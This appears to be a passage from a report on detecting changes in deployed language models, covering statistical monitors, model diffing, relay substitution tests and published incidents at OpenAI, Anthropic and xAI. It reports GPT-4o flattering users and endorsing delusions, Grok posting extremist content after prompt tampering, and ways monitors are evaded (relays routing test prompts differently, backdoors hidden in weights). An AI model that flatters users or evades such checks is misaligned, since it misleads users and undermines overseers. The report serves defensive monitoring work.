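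The search failed to find a border input on about a quarter of 131 commercial endpoints. Two endpoints also hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced. Border inputs are specific to a model, so an operator who uses several models has to search for border inputs on each one. A prompt that worked on one endpoint was 2.4 times as likely as another prompt to work on a different provider's copy of the same model, but hardly more likely to work on a different model.

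### Learning what to watch

Fixed probes are useful for detecting changes in the model. To detect changes in what users ask or in the answers they receive, the operator has to monitor real traffic and decide what to measure. A monitor that counts mentions of one drug quickly detects a change in how often that drug comes up, but misses everything else. A monitor that measures how unusual each text is overall can detect many kinds of change, but detects each of them slowly.

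In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor choose its measure as data arrives. After each text or image, the monitor uses the data so far to estimate when a change began and what changed, then bets that the next item will show the same difference. It compares the new item with a calibration set collected during normal operation, and raises an alarm when its combined winnings pass a threshold. Because the monitor places each bet before it sees the item that settles it, choosing a measure after seeing earlier data doesn't invalidate the false-alarm rate, as it normally would.

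The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, but in the experiments 30 calibration items were enough to keep the false-alarm interval near its target. The theory also assumes the items are independent.

One version of the monitor represents each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. Another has a language model propose yes-or-no questions that might separate old texts from new ones. The researchers tested both on restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based version detected the change faster than the other practical methods and soon arrived at questions about ambiance. It was also faster than a fixed monitor set up to track ambiance from the start, because the researchers' phrases for the topic matched the actual reviews poorly.

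They also monitored clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists, along with the doctors' edits, before and after a known update to the system. All the adaptive monitors detected the change faster than the fixed ones. The embedding version did better than the yes-or-no questions because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the alarm by showing that doctors less often had to reorganize a note or delete unnecessary material, which matched the doctors' own reports that the notes had improved.

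The changes in these tests were large. In the experiments that used artificial shifts, the share of affected reviews or photographs rose by 36 to 65 percentage points. A monitor that learns what to measure doesn't need a slice defined in advance, but if only 0.1% of notes changed, it would still be slowed by having so few affected notes to learn from.

### From an alarm to a cause

None of the any-change tests can show whether a change is harmful. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does not attempt to distinguish a new model from new hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* reports that its monitor flagged a provider's endpoint, and that the provider confirmed it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm correctly detected a change but was not evidence of tampering.

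An alarm is more informative when the operator does not expect the model to change. If a provider has promised to keep a model fixed, an alarm is a good reason to investigate. If the developer ships an update every month, the test will raise an alarm each time. A poisoned update will look much like a clean one, so the operator has to find out what else changed.

Model diffing searches for systematic differences between two models and can reveal ones that nobody thought to test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a method in which a language model describes the differences between two models' outputs with one that extracts interpretable features. The two performed about equally well, though the language model usually gave more abstract descriptions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares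 the models' internal representations instead, which requires access to both models' weights. Comparing outputs reveals a triggered change only if some prompts contain the trigger.

### Changes that a fixed probe does not reach

If someone compromised the model before the operator recorded the baseline, every later comparison will show no change. A slice chart can still sometimes reveal the problem, because graders judge answers against the facts. A 95% error rate on shingles questions is alarming even if it hasn't changed since the first day. Log probabilities can't be judged this way, because no value is right or wrong in itself.

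An operator who doesn't trust the baseline can compare the model with a trusted copy instead of with its own past behavior. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to relays, which resell access to other companies' models. In its test, the relay and the trusted copy each choose repeatedly from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in which options they favor, so the pattern of choices helps identify the model.

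The test uses five prompts and combines their *p*-values in a way that lets one strong result dominate. If one prompt gives *p* = 0.0001 and the others give 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005, five times the smallest. This is another case where separate tests need only a small correction. With 250 requests, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for the four models whose costs the researchers examined. It detects substitution, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that the trusted copy also has.

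A probe also has to take the same path as users' questions. The medical assistant adds a system prompt (a standing set of instructions) and looks up documents before it answers. If the operator sends the letter "x" directly to the underlying model, the test will miss any tampering with those instructions. Sending the probe through the whole application can help, but Miao and colleagues found that their test detected changes to settings such as the system prompt for some models and often missed them for others. Deleting the page on shingles would probably not affect the reply to "x", because nothing in that prompt would lead the assistant to look up the page. A chart of shingles answers would detect the deletion within a few cases.

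Routing can also send test prompts and users' questions to different models. A provider might send medical questions to a cheaper model and everything else to the original one, and a relay might recognize the test prompts and send only those to the model it advertises. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute model, but only if the relay chooses those requests without regard to their content. If the relay treats test prompts differently, the estimate describes only the test traffic, not the answers patients receive.

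## Changes found in deployed systems

AI companies have published accounts of several faults that reached users in 2025 and 2026. The accounts describe the tests the company ran, their results and how the fault was discovered, but none includes enough data to reconstruct a control chart. User complaints led to most of the discoveries.

### An update that users liked in tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that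 OpenAI withdrew the new version after widespread complaints, including that the model supported outright delusions.

OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, but none tested for sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

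The A/B test had a weakness in this case. OpenAI had trained this version with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. An A/B test that uses similar ratings will then show the change as an improvement.

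The change was abrupt, its effect was accidental, and it affected conversations on many topics. Accuracy could have fallen in conversations where the user was mistaken and the model agreed. But a mathematics test in which nobody states a wrong opinion can't measure that, and OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for live conversations. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

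### Misrouted requests and corrupted text

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three accidental faults in the systems that run its Claude models. In one, which began on August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs and got worse answers. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began.

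Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose their error rate rose from 5% to 25%. If 0.8% of answers were misrouted, the average error rate would rise by 0.16 percentage points, and the best chart with one false alarm per million graded answers would need about 92,000 graded answers to detect the change. If 16% were misrouted, the average would rise by 3.2 points and the chart would need about 900. On Amazon's Bedrock service, where the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, the chart would need more than 400,000.

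Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test can still end with the right answer. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server also cannot detect a routing error. Anthropic plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such faults.

The misrouting also affected some people much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A chart of errors per user could reveal this clustering, which an average over all requests hides.

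A separate fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters.

Software can count such characters in every answer without waiting for labels. Suppose they normally appear in one in 100,000 English answers, and the fault raises that to one in 1,000. A chart of this count could raise an alarm at about the second bad answer, after roughly 2,000 answers, while keeping false alarms more than a million answers apart. If each bad answer also counted as an error in a chart of overall accuracy, that chart would need about 160,000 graded answers to detect the fault.

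The remaining fault was much harder to reproduce. A code change in late August exposed an error in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's TPU chips, which sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround had hidden the error since December 2024, until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

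User reports were also a noisy signal. Anthropic found the first complaints in early August hard to distinguish from normal variation, and began investigating late in the month, when they became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic distribution. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the service also had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. These problems probably raised the normal level of complaints. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

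The complaints still contained information that the tests lacked. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status updates, credits detailed community reports with helping the company identify and isolate the faults.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. The company's API was unaffected, so outside tests of the model through the API would not have detected them.

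On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. It announced the change inside the product. Its internal tests had detected slightly lower performance and much shorter waits on most tasks, but they could not show whether users would accept the lower performance. Users said they would rather have the better answers, and Anthropic restored the high setting on April 7.

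On March 26, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting reasoning at every later turn of that session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. This was an accidental triggered change, with a pause of more than an hour as the trigger.

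The bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff. A test that never leaves a session idle for an hour can't reveal it, just as a test without the trigger phrase can't reveal a backdoor. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

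On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

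A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose it means three percentage points on a test where the model normally scores 80%. If the test has 500 problems and the two versions' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.5 points. The test would need about 1,400 problems for a three-point drop to be twice its standard error. In live use, the best chart with γ = 1,000,000 would need about 2,500 graded tasks to detect the drop. The same drop in two models is stronger evidence than a drop in one, provided Anthropic didn't pick this test from many because of its result.

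Anthropic writes that, because the three changes affected different slices of traffic at different times, "the aggregate effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

### Altered prompts in Grok

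Deliberate changes aimed at one topic have been confirmed in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). Users of the social network X found the instruction in the prompt, which xAI let them read, and the company removed it.

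Questions about who spreads misinformation are probably a tiny share of Grok's traffic, so this change could hardly have affected average accuracy. The users who exposed it could point to the instruction itself and did not need to estimate an error rate.

On May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. Euronews (2025) found that most of the questions Grok was answering had nothing to do with the country, and some were about baseball or video games. The behavior lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorized, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes.

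The instruction was about one topic, but it affected replies on many others, which made it conspicuous. If half of Grok's replies had counted as errors, compared with a normal 5%, the best accuracy chart would have raised an alarm within about 20 graded replies, but getting those replies graded within hours would have been difficult. xAI has not said what its metrics showed, but it promised a team that would respond around the clock to incidents its automated systems miss.

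In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update late on July 7 had accidentally added outdated instructions. These told Grok to reply like a human, match the tone of a post and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI said the instructions made Grok repeat extremist views from the posts it was answering. The company noticed the replies the next morning, and the update was active for 16 hours. On this account, the change was partly triggered, because the worst replies depended on what users had already written.

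xAI's explanation is open to doubt. Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had deliberately added a different instruction, about making politically incorrect claims, the weekend before and removed it that Tuesday, July 8. The programmer Willison (2025) points out that xAI's explanation did not blame this instruction but other lines. He also quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change alone could push a model this far. The evidence shows that Grok's behavior changed abruptly, but the account of the cause depends mainly on xAI's word.

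The Grok cases suggest that operators can detect prompt changes without statistics, by having software compare the current prompt with the last approved one character by character and report any difference at once. The comparison has to use the complete text that reaches the model. If xAI's account of the July incident is right, the outdated instructions came from code that ran before the model received the post, so checking only the main prompt file would have missed them. An exact comparison of a model's weights can also show that someone replaced them, but it can't show whether an approved update contains a backdoor.

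### Measurements by outsiders

Researchers outside the companies have also looked for changes. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper's first edition reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing from 52% to 10%.

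The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these results did not show a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the score measured a change in the model's usual guess. The June version also put formatting marks around its code, which the coding test treated as part of the program. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy fell by less, from 84% to 51%.

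Both sides can be right, because behavior can change without a loss of ability. An operator whose software ran GPT-4's code unedited would have seen real failures in June, and an alarm would have been useful. But the operator would have had to read the outputs to find the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also points out that the study compared versions that OpenAI openly offered as different. The study therefore did not test for unannounced changes.

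Continuous testing with benchmarks has been hard to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which tested five language models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own log-probability test was cheap enough to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They collected more than 1.7 million responses and flagged 37 suspected changes.

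| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Total observation (endpoint-years) | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
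| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The researchers had no independent record of when the models changed. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore could not determine how many of the 37 alarms were correct or how many changes went undetected.

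Because the alarm threshold was 12 standard deviations, random false alarms are unlikely, but small changes probably went unflagged.

Differences between providers are also uncertain, because most of the counts are small. If changes occur independently, Fireworks' nine changes are consistent with a true rate between about 1.0 and 4.2 per endpoint-year, and Azure's two with a rate between about 0.15 and 4.5. OpenAI's zero changes are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4. These ranges are too narrow if a provider updates several endpoints together, because those changes are not independent. Two of the 37 changes appear twice, on the free and paid endpoints of the same model.

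Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. One flagged change was probably a superficial difference in how the provider converted tokens to text, because the probabilities had stayed the same. The survey did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the changes made answers worse.

### Which changes become public

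The companies' accounts give a rough idea of how long each change lasted before they corrected it.

| Change | Kind | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Broad, accidental effect of an update | 3 days |
| Claude misrouting | A varying share of requests, accidental | 30 days |
| Claude corrupted text | Occasional wrong characters, accidental | 8 days |
| Claude token selection | Intermittent, accidental | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
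| Claude Code reasoning effort | Broad, deliberate and announced | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Triggered by an idle session, accidental | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limit | Broad, deliberate, with an unintended loss of quality | 4 days |
| Grok, February | Narrow, deliberate | Brief |
| Grok, May | Aimed at one topic but spread widely, deliberate | Several hours |
| Grok, July | Partly triggered, accidental according to xAI | 16 hours |

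None of these changes clearly grew in many small steps. The misrouting came closest, but it grew mainly because of a single change in traffic distribution. Slow changes may be rare, or they may be hard to recognize because users see no sudden difference.

Companies usually acted sooner when the output was more shocking. Replies that praised Hitler lasted less than a day, while a moderate drop in answer quality lasted a month. The length limit in Claude Code is an exception, probably because Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limit. These times exclude faults that nobody has noticed, so they underestimate how long a typical fault lasts.

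A narrow fault in specialist advice is much less likely to become publicly known than ChatGPT's flattery, which a huge number of people could see at once and compare online. Suppose 40 patients a day ask a medical assistant about shingles, it never mentions the vaccine, and one patient in 10,000 notices and reports the omission. The first report would arrive after 250 days on average, and the clinics might treat it as an isolated mistake.

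Most known cases were accidents or had unintended effects, but this doesn't show how common deliberate tampering is. Tampering can be designed to escape notice. It can also be harder for a company to discuss, since publishing the details of an attack may help other attackers or expose the company to lawsuits. The confirmed deliberate changes to Grok were in its prompt, where investigators could read the instruction, whereas a change hidden in a model's weights leaves no such text.

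The absence of a backdoor from these accounts is therefore weak evidence that deployed models contain none. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model contains a backdoor, and that if it does, there is a 5% chance that someone would have found and reported it by now. Hearing of no report should lower the estimate only from 10% to about 9.5%.
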